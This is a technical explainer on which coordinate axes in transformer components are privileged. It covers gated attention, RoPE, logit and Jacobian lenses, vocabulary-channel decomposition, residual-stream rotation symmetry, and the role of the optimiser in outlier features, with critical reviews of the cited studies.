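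If a head has an elementwise gate, rotating its values changes its output. Suppose the head's averaged value is (1, 1) and the gates are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives (0.9, 0.1). If we rotate the values by 45 degrees anticlockwise, the average becomes (0, 1.41), the gates reduce it to (0, 0.14), and rotating back yields (0.1, 0.1). On another token with the same average, the gates might be 0.1 and 0.9, so the correct output is (0.1, 0.9), but the gated vector after the rotation is (0, 1.27). No output matrix can correct both results, because the two gated vectors lie along the same axis and the correct outputs point in different directions.

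We can still only reorder the coordinates together with their gates and multiply each value coordinate by any nonzero number, so its sign is still a convention. The same freedom exists for a SwiGLU unit's up and down vectors.

| Design | What we can still change | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Plain queries and keys | Any invertible matrix | Proved by Morrow |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | One rotation and one scale per pair | Derivation; also stated by Bento |
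| RoPE plus per-coordinate normalisation | Quarter turns in pairs with unequal gains | Derivation |
| Values without a gate | Any invertible matrix | Proved by Morrow |
| Values with a headwise gate | Any invertible matrix | Derivation |
| Values with an elementwise gate | Reorderings and nonzero rescalings | Derivation |

Qiu and colleagues compared these designs in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters. The baseline reached a perplexity of 6.026, the elementwise gate 5.761 and the headwise gate 5.792. The headwise gate gave almost 90% of the improvement with 1.6 million extra parameters instead of 201 million, so most of the benefit evidently doesn't depend on having special axes.

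The results for two of their other variants are consistent with this. Perplexity fell to 5.847 when they normalised the length of each head's output, which favours no particular basis, but only to 5.975 when they applied SiLU to each coordinate, which favours the coordinate axes.

Qwen's developers nevertheless adopted a gate for each coordinate. Qiu et al. state in the conference abstract that Qwen3-Next uses the output gate they found most effective. According to vLLM's *fused qk norm rope*, each head in Qwen3.5 has a gate vector as long as its query. Most layers lack these gates because they replace softmax attention with a recurrent mechanism. In *gated attention*, Raschka counts 12 gated attention layers out of 48 in Qwen3-Next and 15 out of 60 in a large Qwen3.5 model. *TokenGate* (2026) describes the same one-in-four pattern in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

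In the elementwise experiment, gate values averaged 0.116 and most were near zero, so the model nearly switches off many coordinates on a given token. This makes gated value coordinates the most promising place inside a head to look for interpretable axes. But Qiu and colleagues measured only performance and sparsity, and didn't examine what individual coordinates respond to.

### Massive values in queries and keys

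If RoPE singles out planes in the query-key space and nothing singles out axes in an ungated value space, trained models might show the difference. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) found such a pattern in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*. For each coordinate of each head, they took the square root of the sum of its squared values over a text, and called the result massive if it was more than five times the average for that head.

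Jin and colleagues found that massive values clustered in certain coordinates of the query and key vectors, at similar places in different heads, but not in the value vectors. The clusters appeared in all the RoPE models tested, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, but not in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT or Jamba, which don't use RoPE. They also compared GPT-Neo with GPT-NeoX, which they describe as differing only in RoPE. But GPT-NeoX is a much larger model, so the comparison isn't fully controlled.

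The massive values were concentrated in the slow pairs. Over 1,000 tokens, the slowest pair in the original design turns by less than 7 degrees, so its contribution to a score barely depends on distance. This makes slow pairs suitable for comparing content, and Jin and colleagues think the model uses them this way. The pattern was already present in queries and keys before the model applied RoPE, so the rotation cannot have produced it. The model must have learned during training to put larger values in the coordinates that RoPE turns slowly.

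The values formed two matching clusters, one in each half of the head's coordinates. Many RoPE implementations pair coordinate i with coordinate i + 64 in a head with 128 coordinates, so the two clusters suggest that both members of a pair tend to be large. That fits the derivation, in which RoPE singles out the plane spanned by each pair but neither axis within it.

We can shrink a pair in the keys and enlarge it in the queries without changing the function, so the size of a key coordinate alone is arbitrary. But the product of the two lengths is fixed, so if a pair is massive in both the keys and the queries, the pattern does not come from an arbitrary choice of scale. Another weakness is that Jin and colleagues did not subtract each coordinate's average. A coordinate with a large but nearly constant value would therefore count as massive, even though in a slow pair a constant part of the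 keys adds almost the same amount to the scores of all nearby tokens.

Researchers tested what massive values do by replacing the largest coordinate of each query and key with an average while the model read the prompt. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77–87% to 4–16% in three models. Accuracy at retrieving a number hidden in the prompt fell from 100% to at most 9%. Accuracy remained higher, at 76–88%, on questions about which country a city is in, which the models can answer from memory. Replacing the smallest coordinates instead had almost no effect.

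Jin and colleagues conclude that massive values matter mainly for using information in the prompt, but the results could also reflect more general damage to the models. When the models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy fell to between 2% and 11%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had probably stopped giving usable answers. The control is also a poor match, because replacing a tiny coordinate changes a vector much less than replacing its largest one.

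The intervention also depends on arbitrary axes. If a pair has the values (10, 0), replacing the largest coordinate removes nearly all of it. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives (7.1, 7.1), and the same procedure then removes only half of its squared length. Replacing whole pairs would avoid this problem. The experiment is good evidence that these models rely on a few large query and key components, but weaker evidence about individual coordinates.

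### Predicting induction heads from the weights

Bento avoids choosing axes by working only with the product W_QᵀR_ΔW_K. To measure how much this product changes with distance, Bento subtracts its value at distance zero, sums the squares of all entries in the difference, and divides by the same sum for the product at distance zero. ρ is the average of this ratio over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. Every change of basis that RoPE allows leaves ρ the same.

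In the simplest case, a head uses one pair and reads it with perpendicular key vectors of equal length. Rotating the pair by an angle θ gives a ratio of 4 sin²(θ/2). This ratio is 0.92 for the fastest pair when the tokens are neighbours, but only 0.013 for the slowest pair even when they are 1,000 tokens apart. A head that relies on slow pairs therefore has a low ρ. If a head's ρ is exactly zero, its scores do not vary across the sampled distances.

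Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token by its content, so Bento expected them to have a low ρ. The study measured how strongly each head performs induction on repeated random sequences and computed the rank correlation between this strength and ρ in four models.

| Model | Correlation with induction | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of heads by ρ |
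| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

The correlations are substantial for a number computed without any text, but ρ can only narrow the search. In Mistral-7B, the lowest 30% of the 1,024 heads is still about 300 heads. Bento treats a low ρ as necessary but not sufficient for induction, and says that ρ measures what a head's weights allow, not what the head does on a given input. Other heads that match content regardless of distance should also have a low ρ. Changes in the scores that the softmax would remove also affect ρ, although Bento expects weight decay to keep these changes small.

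Bento also used ρ to decide which heads to modify with YaRN, a method that rescales RoPE so that a model can handle longer texts. Modifying only the half of Mistral-7B's heads with the highest ρ raised perplexity on short texts from 7.63 to 12.92, while modifying all heads raised it to 19.37. Changing fewer heads might do less damage regardless of which heads are chosen, and Bento reports no comparison with a random half, so the induction result is stronger evidence that ρ captures a real property of heads.

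### Quantisation as a practical test

Quantisation stores a model's weights or activations with fewer bits by rounding them to a coarse grid. The largest value sets the spacing of the grid, so one outlier makes the rounding worse for all other values. A suitable rotation can reduce the largest value. For instance, it can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which allows a grid twice as fine. Knowing which rotations the weights can absorb is therefore useful for quantisation.

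In *Gauge Quant*, Bento and Seabra (2026) describe two earlier methods: QuaRot, which inserts randomised rotations at several points in a model, and SpinQuant, which learns the rotations after training so that the quantised model performs well. Their own method, GaugeQuant, learns rotations during a short period of further training by penalising large activations. The penalty adjusts only the rotations, not the model's weights.

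A rotation of the value-output space can be merged into W_V and W_O, so it adds no work when the model runs. In the query-key space, RoPE allows only one rotation angle per pair of dimensions, which Bento and Seabra judged too little freedom to suppress outliers. In a SwiGLU layer, only the reverse rotation can be merged into the weights, so the model has to compute the forward rotation for every token. Even with rotations limited to blocks of 64 units, this added 3.2–5.1% to the running time of the MLP block at the dimensions of Llama 2 7B.

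At full precision, the rotated models had the same perplexity (9.56 for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 4.08 for Llama 2 7B) as models given the same extra training without rotations. With weights rounded to 4 bits, the rotations reduced perplexity from 27.69 to 16.76 in the Qwen model and from 13.22 to 5.45 in the Llama model. These perplexities come from a single passage of 2,048 tokens. On five reasoning benchmarks, with both weights and activations rounded to 4 bits, the rotations improved the Qwen model's average score but not the Llama model's.

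The improvement doesn't show that the native value axes were special. Bento and Seabra rotated the values and the MLP units together, so the gain could come mostly from the MLP. An optimised rotation could also beat the native axes even if these were no different from random ones. The method does confirm that the value-output space in these models can be rotated exactly without extra computation. In the gated attention layers of Qwen3-Next, an elementwise gate sits between W_V and W_O, so the model would have to undo the rotation before applying the gate. This would add computation for every token, as undoing the rotation already does in the MLP.

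## Logits and the vocabulary

The logits have the most firmly fixed axes in a transformer. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 logits, one per vocabulary token. The rotations that help with quantisation cannot be applied to them, because no later weight matrix could undo the change of coordinates. Each logit's meaning also comes from outside the network. The tokenizer, which converts text to token numbers and back, determines which piece of text logit 812 stands for, and training rewards a high probability for that token whenever it comes next.

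### One free constant

The softmax gives token i the probability p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where z is the vector of logits, so p_i/p_j = exp(z_i − z_j). Two logit vectors therefore give the same probabilities if and only if they differ by the same constant in every coordinate.

An example with a three-token vocabulary shows what this rules out. The last column gives the training loss, −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the first token, which is the correct one here.

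| Change to the logits | Logits | Probabilities | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.41 |
| Add 5 to each | (7, 6, 5) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.41 |
| Swap the first two | (1, 2, 0) | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | 1.41 |
| Rotate the first two axes by 45 degrees | (0.71, 2.12, 0) | 0.178, 0.734, 0.088 | 1.72 |
| Double each | (4, 2, 0) | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.14 |

The rotation and the swap both change the prediction from the first token to the second. Reordering MLP neurons is harmless because the next matrix can undo the reordering, but swapping the logits for "cat" and "dog" makes the network write "dog" where it used to write "cat". We could renumber the tokenizer's vocabulary to match, but that would redefine the outputs instead of adjusting the weights.

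Adding the same vector b to every row of the unembedding matrix W_U produces the free constant, because it shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, though the amount varies between positions. A raw logit of 12 therefore doesn't determine a token's probability, but a gap of 3 between two tokens' logits always makes one about 20 times as likely as the other. Weight decay favours rows that average to zero, because that choice of b minimises their total squared length. Gemma 2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so adding b there would also shift every input embedding.

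### A named direction for every token

Row t of W_U is a vector w_t in the residual stream, and the logit of token t is the dot product of w_t with the final, normalised stream vector. The direction of w_t therefore corresponds to a specific token, even though its individual coordinates are as arbitrary as those of the stream.

These directions can't form a basis, because Llama 3.1 8B has about 31 of them for each of its 4,096 dimensions. Suppose, in two dimensions, that token A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0.8, 0.6) and C has (0, 1). A stream vector of (0.8, 0.6) equals B's direction, but it also equals 0.8 times A's direction plus 0.6 times C's, so the vector alone doesn't determine whether it represents B or a mixture of A and C. The logits for A, B and C are 0.8, 1 and 0.6, so all three tokens get a high score.

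Because token directions overlap, moving along a token's direction is a poor way to single it out. One step along A's direction raises A's logit by 1 and B's by 0.8. To favour A over B, we can move along A's direction minus B's, (0.2, −0.6), which raises A's logit by 0.2 and lowers B's by 0.2 and C's by 0.6.

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Guda makes the related point that the winning token depends on the margins between logits, not on the size of one projection. Guda also reports that the predicted token's direction lies about 84–87 degrees from the axes along which the stream varies most between prompts. The post treats this as striking, but random directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular anyway, so an angle near 90 degrees is not very surprising. The angle also depends on the arbitrary vector b, which can change the direction of every row without changing any prediction. Angles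 measured from differences between rows would not depend on b.

### The logit lens

Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector is the vector after layer ℓ plus the outputs of all later blocks:

logits = W_U norm(x_ℓ + m_1 + m_2 + …),

where the m terms are those later outputs. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, drops the later outputs and computes W_U norm(x_ℓ). The result is a ranking of tokens for any layer and position. It matches the model's actual output if the later blocks add nothing that changes the differences between logits.

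Calculating logits from the residual stream has to include the final normalisation. In most current models, this divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The division scales all logits equally, so it changes the tokens' probabilities but not their order. The gains can change the order. Suppose the stream is (3, 1) and two tokens have unit vectors along the first and second axes. Ignoring the division, their logits are 3 and 1 without the gains, but 3 and 5 with gains of 1 and 5.

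If we hold the divisor at its value in the full run, the logits are a sum of contributions from each part of the network that writes to the stream. A neuron with activation a and output vector d contributes a(w_t · d), after gains and division, to the logit of token t. This contribution, called the neuron's direct effect, leaves out anything later layers do with the neuron's output and any change the neuron makes to the divisor.

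Rotating the stream at every layer, along with the weights, leaves the lens's output the same, but we can't rotate it at only one layer because the additions carry x_ℓ forward unchanged. All layers therefore share one coordinate system, but the model can still store the same information along different directions at different depths. For example, an early layer might use a direction unlike any token's direction to record that a sentence is about France, and a later head might read that direction and write towards "Paris". The lens at the early layer would then list whichever tokens have directions that happen to overlap with the one for France.

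Even a meaningless direction has a list of top tokens. If the rows of W_U pointed in random directions, the top-scoring of 128,000 tokens would still be more than four standard deviations above the average. Real tokens with related meanings also tend to have similar directions, so the top tokens may well share a theme. A coherent list is therefore weak evidence that the direction is meaningful, for much the same reason that Szegedy and colleagues could find coherent images for random directions.

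Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) compares several lenses. It finds the logit lens reasonable in late layers and less reliable in earlier ones, though still useful in practice. When a model shares its embedding and unembedding matrices, the logit lens at the very start of the network tends to return the current input token instead of a prediction.

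### Writing where the unembedding barely reads

Some directions have almost no direct effect on the probabilities, either because they are nearly perpendicular to every token's row or because they raise all the logits by about the same amount. In both cases, the top-token list reflects only small, accidental differences between the logits.

A neuron that writes along such a direction can still change the output through the normalisation. Suppose the stream produces the logits (2, 1, 0), and a neuron adds a component that W_U maps to zero, perpendicular to the stream and 1.73 times as long. This doubles the stream's length, so the normalisation halves every logit, and the probabilities change from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The ranking stays the same, but the distribution is flatter.

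Stolfo and colleagues described confidence-regulating neurons in 2024. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) cite these neurons in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* as an example of components that work in directions orthogonal to the vocabulary, and acknowledge that their method cannot describe such components. A component can also favour frequent tokens in general, as some outlier coordinates of the residual stream do, and its top tokens then give little information about any topic.

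### Splitting a neuron into vocabulary channels

Avrahamy and colleagues take the dot product of a neuron's weight vector with every token's direction and measure the kurtosis of the results. Adding the same constant to every result changes neither the kurtosis nor the output of a softmax, but the kurtosis does depend on the fixed vocabulary axes.

In Llama 2 7B, the median neuron that earlier work had linked to a single concept had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers. In OLMo-7B, it was higher than 95%. In a later OLMo model, kurtosis started near the Gaussian value and rose sharply early in training, especially in the middle and final layers.

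Their method, ROTATE, tries to split a neuron with a less clear profile into several parts that each have a high kurtosis. Starting from a weight vector w, it searches for a vector v of the same length that minimises

−λ log(1 + K) + 1 − cos(w, v),

where K is the kurtosis of v's token scores minus the Gaussian value of 3, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The first term rewards a few extreme scores, and the rest penalises v for turning away from w. ROTATE then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and repeats the search, 50 times for each weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the results vocabulary channels. Despite the name, the method doesn't rotate the model's axes. It computes each v by reflecting w, using a separate reflection for each channel, and the channels need not be perpendicular.

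The search uses no text, but the evaluation does. A language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and from text that activated it strongly. To test whether the description was faithful, another prompt produced 40 sentences that fitted it and 40 that didn't, and the channel passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others did. In a matching test, a model was given a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the right channel's description from five, four of which came from other neurons. Both tests used gate vectors, so they concern what activates a unit, not what it promotes.

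| Model | Layer | Faithful channels | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 47% | 41% |
| | 4 | 46% | 56% |
| | 8 | 45% | 44% |
| | 18 | 46% | 60% |
| | 24 | 43% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 50% | 41% |
| | 8 | 49% | 36% |
| | 18 | 71% | 55% |
| | 22 | 58% | 49% |

Chance is about 17–25% for faithfulness and 20% for matching. In the four layers where Avrahamy and colleagues also decomposed neurons with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the better SAE variant scored 34–49% on faithfulness and 41–49% on matching, always lower than ROTATE. They conclude that ROTATE works best in middle-to-late layers. This fits the Llama results well, but Gemma's faithfulness scores barely vary with depth.

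The comparison with ordinary token lists is stronger evidence against common practice. Avrahamy and colleagues repeatedly took the top 50 tokens of a gate vector and masked them, treating each group of 50 as a channel. On 20 neurons in Gemma, only 10% of these groups were faithful and 4% of the matches were correct. In a separate sample of 20 gate vectors, 97% of the channels' top tokens fell outside the top 200 of the original vector's list. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, about the same as for tokens chosen at random.

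With so many token directions available, a search for high kurtosis may find concentrated directions near almost any vector. The matching test shows that a neuron's own channels describe it better than another neuron's channels do. Showing that neurons are better units than other directions would also require running the method on random mixtures of neurons' weight vectors.

The ablation results are good, but the method partly guarantees them. For each text, Avrahamy and colleagues found the channel most aligned with the stream and removed it from the gate vector. The neuron's activation fell towards zero, while removing other channels left it nearly unchanged. But removing the component that overlaps most with an input should reduce the response to that input whatever the component means. On the output side, they inserted the neuron's output vector into a prompt that led the model to describe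 its content. Removing a channel cut the frequency of that channel's tokens by 87–90%, and removing a different one raised it by 14–24%. This is better evidence that the channels carry separate content, although the model normally receives the vector at a later layer, mixed with everything else in the stream.

### Accounting for the later layers

The logit lens treats the layers after ℓ as if they passed the stream on unchanged. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* replaces this assumption with a measurement. For each layer, the researchers calculated the Jacobian, the matrix that shows how a small change in the stream at one position changes the final stream at that position and later ones. They averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J_ℓ. Their Jacobian lens is

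softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ x_ℓ)),

and the logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity. If later layers usually turn some direction into the one for "Paris", the Jacobian lens names it "Paris" even when it has no overlap with that token's row. The average is over many contexts, so the lens picks out what a direction tends to make the model say at some point, not only what comes next. An earlier alternative, the tuned lens, trains a matrix for each layer to match the model's output. The researchers found that it tended to skip the intermediate steps of a computation and show the answer.

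Each row of W_U J_ℓ is also a direction that corresponds to a token, and there are too many rows to form a basis. The researchers approximated each activation as a sum of at most about 25 of these directions with positive weights. These sums never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the residual stream.

Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and changed the stream along two token directions at a time. They swapped the amounts of the two directions in the stream and left everything perpendicular to both unchanged. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with a similar unspoken step, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and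 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The "spider" direction might have worked only because it overlapped with the direction for "8". To test this, the researchers also exchanged the answers' directions. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

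They also built a vector for each unspoken concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They split this vector into a sum of 25 token directions, which held only 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the token-direction part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they stopped it from affecting the token directions in later layers. The token directions therefore contributed far more to the effect than their share of the variance would suggest.

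A token direction can also represent a concept rather than the text the model is about to write. When a Chinese prompt asked for the opposite of "small", the English tokens "big" and "bigger" appeared in the middle layers. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long".

In the middle layers, the next MLP block responded up to about ten times as strongly to a token direction as to a random direction, but it responded to the output directions of individual neurons about as weakly as to random ones. The researchers also rotated the whole set of token directions at random, which preserves the angles between them, and searched for attention heads that copy each set faithfully. The best heads for the original set did clearly better than the best heads for the rotated set. The token directions are therefore special in the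 trained model, even though they are not coordinate axes. The MLP result is rougher because the researchers tested each direction without the rest of the residual stream.

Each of the lens's directions corresponds to a single token, so "prompt injection" can appear only as two separate words, and a list of active words doesn't show how they relate to each other. At some positions, the researchers could not interpret the top tokens. The main interventions used Anthropic's models, whose weights are not public, so other groups would have to test the findings on open models.

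### From promoting a token to meaning it

In the last layer, a unit's direct effect is its whole effect, apart from its influence on the divisor. "This unit promotes these tokens" can therefore describe the output accurately, but only if the sign of the activation is also given. From the token list alone, a reader might conclude that Gerstner and Schütze's "again" unit promotes a word it usually writes against.

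Avrahamy and colleagues describe a unit in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B with two roles. When its activation is positive, as on text about negation and on comparison operators in code, it promotes words like "negative" and "positive". When its activation is negative, as on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817", it promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait". A single list of top tokens would show only the first role. Another unit in the same layer activates on words about riding and lowers their logits, so its top output tokens don't directly describe what activates it.

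A correct token reading in a middle layer can be irrelevant to what the model does, because later computation may not use that token. The Anthropic researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the lens showed the language's name at similar rates in four tasks. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or an author who wrote in it, for example from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text.

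The lens can also miss information that the model has, so a missing token doesn't show that the model lacks it. When the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the number directions did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

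In roughly the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens gives noisy, mostly uninterpretable token lists. Either these layers hold little that the model could put into words, or averaging over so many later layers is too crude to find it. Avrahamy and colleagues got above-chance scores in early layers, but their channel descriptions drew on example texts as well as tokens, so the token lists may account for only part of those scores.

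An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that the change about a third of the way through the network is not an artefact of the lens. The experiment replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. It then measured, without using the lens, where the activation lay between its values for the two pure inputs. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions smoothly. From about 38% of the way through, it stayed close to its value for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

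## The residual stream, where theory predicts no special axes

Some coordinates of the residual stream clearly stand out in trained models, although the architecture gives no reason to expect any coordinate to differ from a random direction. Every transformer block reads the stream through one set of matrices and writes to it through another, and no activation function acts on the stream's own coordinates.

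### A rotation that every block can absorb

Let R be any rotation matrix. Suppose we multiply every token embedding by R, replace each matrix W_out that writes to the stream with RW_out, and replace each matrix W_in that reads from it with W_inRᵀ. Because Rᵀ undoes R, each block computes W_inRᵀRx = W_inx, as before. Its output is rotated by R, like the stream it is added to, so their sum is rotated by R too. Multiplying the unembedding matrix on the right by Rᵀ undoes this rotation, so the logits don't change.

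Without normalisation, any invertible matrix would work in place of R. RMSNorm, the normalisation step in Llama and most other recent models, divides the stream by its root mean square, which is its length divided by √d. Stretching the stream unevenly changes its length by an amount that depends on its direction, but rotating it doesn't change its length. For example, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). If we first rotate (3, 4) to (5, 0), RMSNorm gives (1.41, 0), and rotating back gives (0.85, 1.13) again.

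RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and this step does depend on the axes. With gains of 2 and 1, the two routes in the example give (1.70, 1.13) and (1.70, 2.26). But before rotating, we can multiply the gains into the columns of the next matrices and set every gain to 1. *SliceGPT* (2024) relies on this symmetry, and *QuaRot* (2024) restates it as a theorem about transformers in general.

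Models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, such as Gemma 2, are an exception, because folding the final gains into the unembedding would make it differ from the embedding. If the final gains all differ in size, the shared matrix can absorb only reorderings and sign flips of the stream's coordinates. Strictly speaking, the architecture of these models does privilege a basis, but that basis is no longer privileged once we store the two matrices separately.

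"SliceGPT" uses the symmetry to make models smaller. It rotates the stream so that the directions with the least activation line up with the last coordinates, then deletes those coordinates. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, also account for how strongly each direction affects the output. After removing 30% of the stream's dimensions from Llama 3.2 3B, their method gave a perplexity of 30.1, compared with 57.2 for SliceGPT and 11.8 for the full model. The amount of activation in a direction is therefore an incomplete measure of its importance, and so is the size of an unusually large coordinate.

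### LayerNorm adds one special direction

GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then rescales the result. The subtraction turns (4, 1, 1) into (2, −1, −1). It removes the stream's component along (1, 1, …, 1), so no block can read anything written in that direction.

Mean subtraction singles out one direction, but that direction doesn't favour any coordinate because it makes the same angle with every axis. In GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions, its cosine with each axis is only 0.036. Any rotation that keeps this direction fixed leaves mean subtraction unaffected, and such rotations can mix the coordinates thoroughly.

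We can remove even this special direction. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* writes the mean subtraction as multiplication by M = I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is a column of ones. If we multiply the embeddings and every writing matrix by M, the stream always has a mean of zero, so LayerNorm's mean subtraction has no effect. LayerNorm then works like RMSNorm, and every rotation cancels.

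Yukhimchuk and colleagues tested how much models need the parts of normalisation that depend on the axes. They replaced the normalisation in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B with a version of RMSNorm that uses a single gain for all coordinates and therefore commutes with rotations without folding. After fine-tuning, perplexity was only 0.4% higher.

### Large values on the native axes

Tim Dettmers reported that a few residual-stream coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times those of any other, which contradicts the prediction. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues looked for the same effect in a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a test batch. As the first section described, kurtosis was far above 3 on the native axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

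Elhage and colleagues first suspected that LayerNorm made the residual stream's axes special, since it was the only operation in the model's forward pass that obviously depends on the axes. They trained a model with a single-gain RMSNorm instead. It performed equally well, but its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

Another possible cause was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and adding a small number to a very large one loses digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues tested this by rotating the weights of the trained single-gain model. The loss rose slightly on average, but by far less than it varies between random seeds, so the finished model doesn't depend on its original axes.

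Rounding could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. In one, every layer used the same rotation, so the stream's axes differed from those in which the layers compute, but the difference was the same for every layer. In the other, every read and write had its own rotation.

| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis on the axes the layers use |
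|---|---|---|
| No inserted rotation | Far above 3 | The same, since the axes coincide |
| One shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | About as high as without a rotation |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly raised, mostly in early layers |

Both models trained as well as the original. The large values followed the axes in which the layers' weights are laid out, and mostly disappeared when the layers no longer shared axes. Elhage and colleagues took this as strong evidence that rounding was not the cause. They provisionally attributed the large values to the Adam optimiser, the strongest remaining candidate among the parts of the process that treat coordinates separately.

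### Why Adam depends on the axes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If two weights have steady gradients of 4 and 1, SGD moves the first four times as far as the second, whereas Adam moves both the same distance.

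Suppose we rotate these two weights so that the gradient becomes (4.12, 0). SGD takes the same step, only rotated. Adam now moves only along the first axis, which in the original coordinates is the direction (0.97, 0.24) instead of (1, 1). Adam's path through weight space therefore depends on the axes we use to describe the weights.

If rotating the residual stream doesn't change the model's loss, SGD started from rotated weights produces a rotated copy of the same trained model. Momentum and ordinary weight decay don't change this. The usual Gaussian starting weights are equally likely in every orientation, so SGD should treat the coordinate axes no differently from any other directions. This argument requires each normalisation layer to use one gain for all coordinates. Separate gains are learned parameters attached to individual coordinates, so they can favour the axes during training,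 even though we can fold them into other weights afterwards.

### Replacing the optimiser

Two independent researchers tested the prediction in 2024 on a model with 12 million parameters, trained on simple synthetic stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 with SGD and momentum. Both models reached the same loss, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps, so the difference wasn't due to one model being worse. The model was very small, but larger experiments followed.

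In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. They built OrthoAdam, an optimizer that multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, runs Adam in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. The runs below all use a modified softmax that lets a head give little attention to every token at once.

| Optimiser | Normalisation gains | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
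|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| Adam | Single | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | Single | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | Single | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | Single | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Single | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

RMSProp, like Adam, divides each weight's update by the size of its recent gradients. The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others. OrthoAdam is the better comparison because it reaches nearly the same perplexity as Adam in the same number of steps. Its kurtosis is 3.0, compared with 140 for Adam.

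But the last row shows that Adam isn't the only cause. With a separate gain for each coordinate, kurtosis was higher under OrthoAdam than in any of the Adam runs above. Adam and separate gains can apparently each produce special axes, which would explain why Elhage and colleagues still found such axes after removing the gains.

The softmax also affects kurtosis. An ordinary softmax makes every head distribute all its attention, so many heads put most of it on the first token, which develops especially large activations. In the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model with an ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis on later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but on the first token only from 514.9 to 446.4. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam had almost no effect on later tokens (170.0 with Adam, 169.5 with OrthoAdam), and their kurtosis fell to 6.9 only when Kaul and colleagues also changed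 the softmax. They regard first-token attention and outlier coordinates as separate problems, but the Llama result suggests that the two interact.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* that normalisation also contributes. Outliers appeared with every version of normalisation they tried, including one with no learned gains. But when they removed the normalisation layers and stabilised training in other ways, kurtosis in a 1.2-billion-parameter model stayed at or below about 20, even with a variant of Adam, and perplexity was the same. One way to reconcile these results is that Adam determines the outliers' directions, while normalisation lets them grow large.

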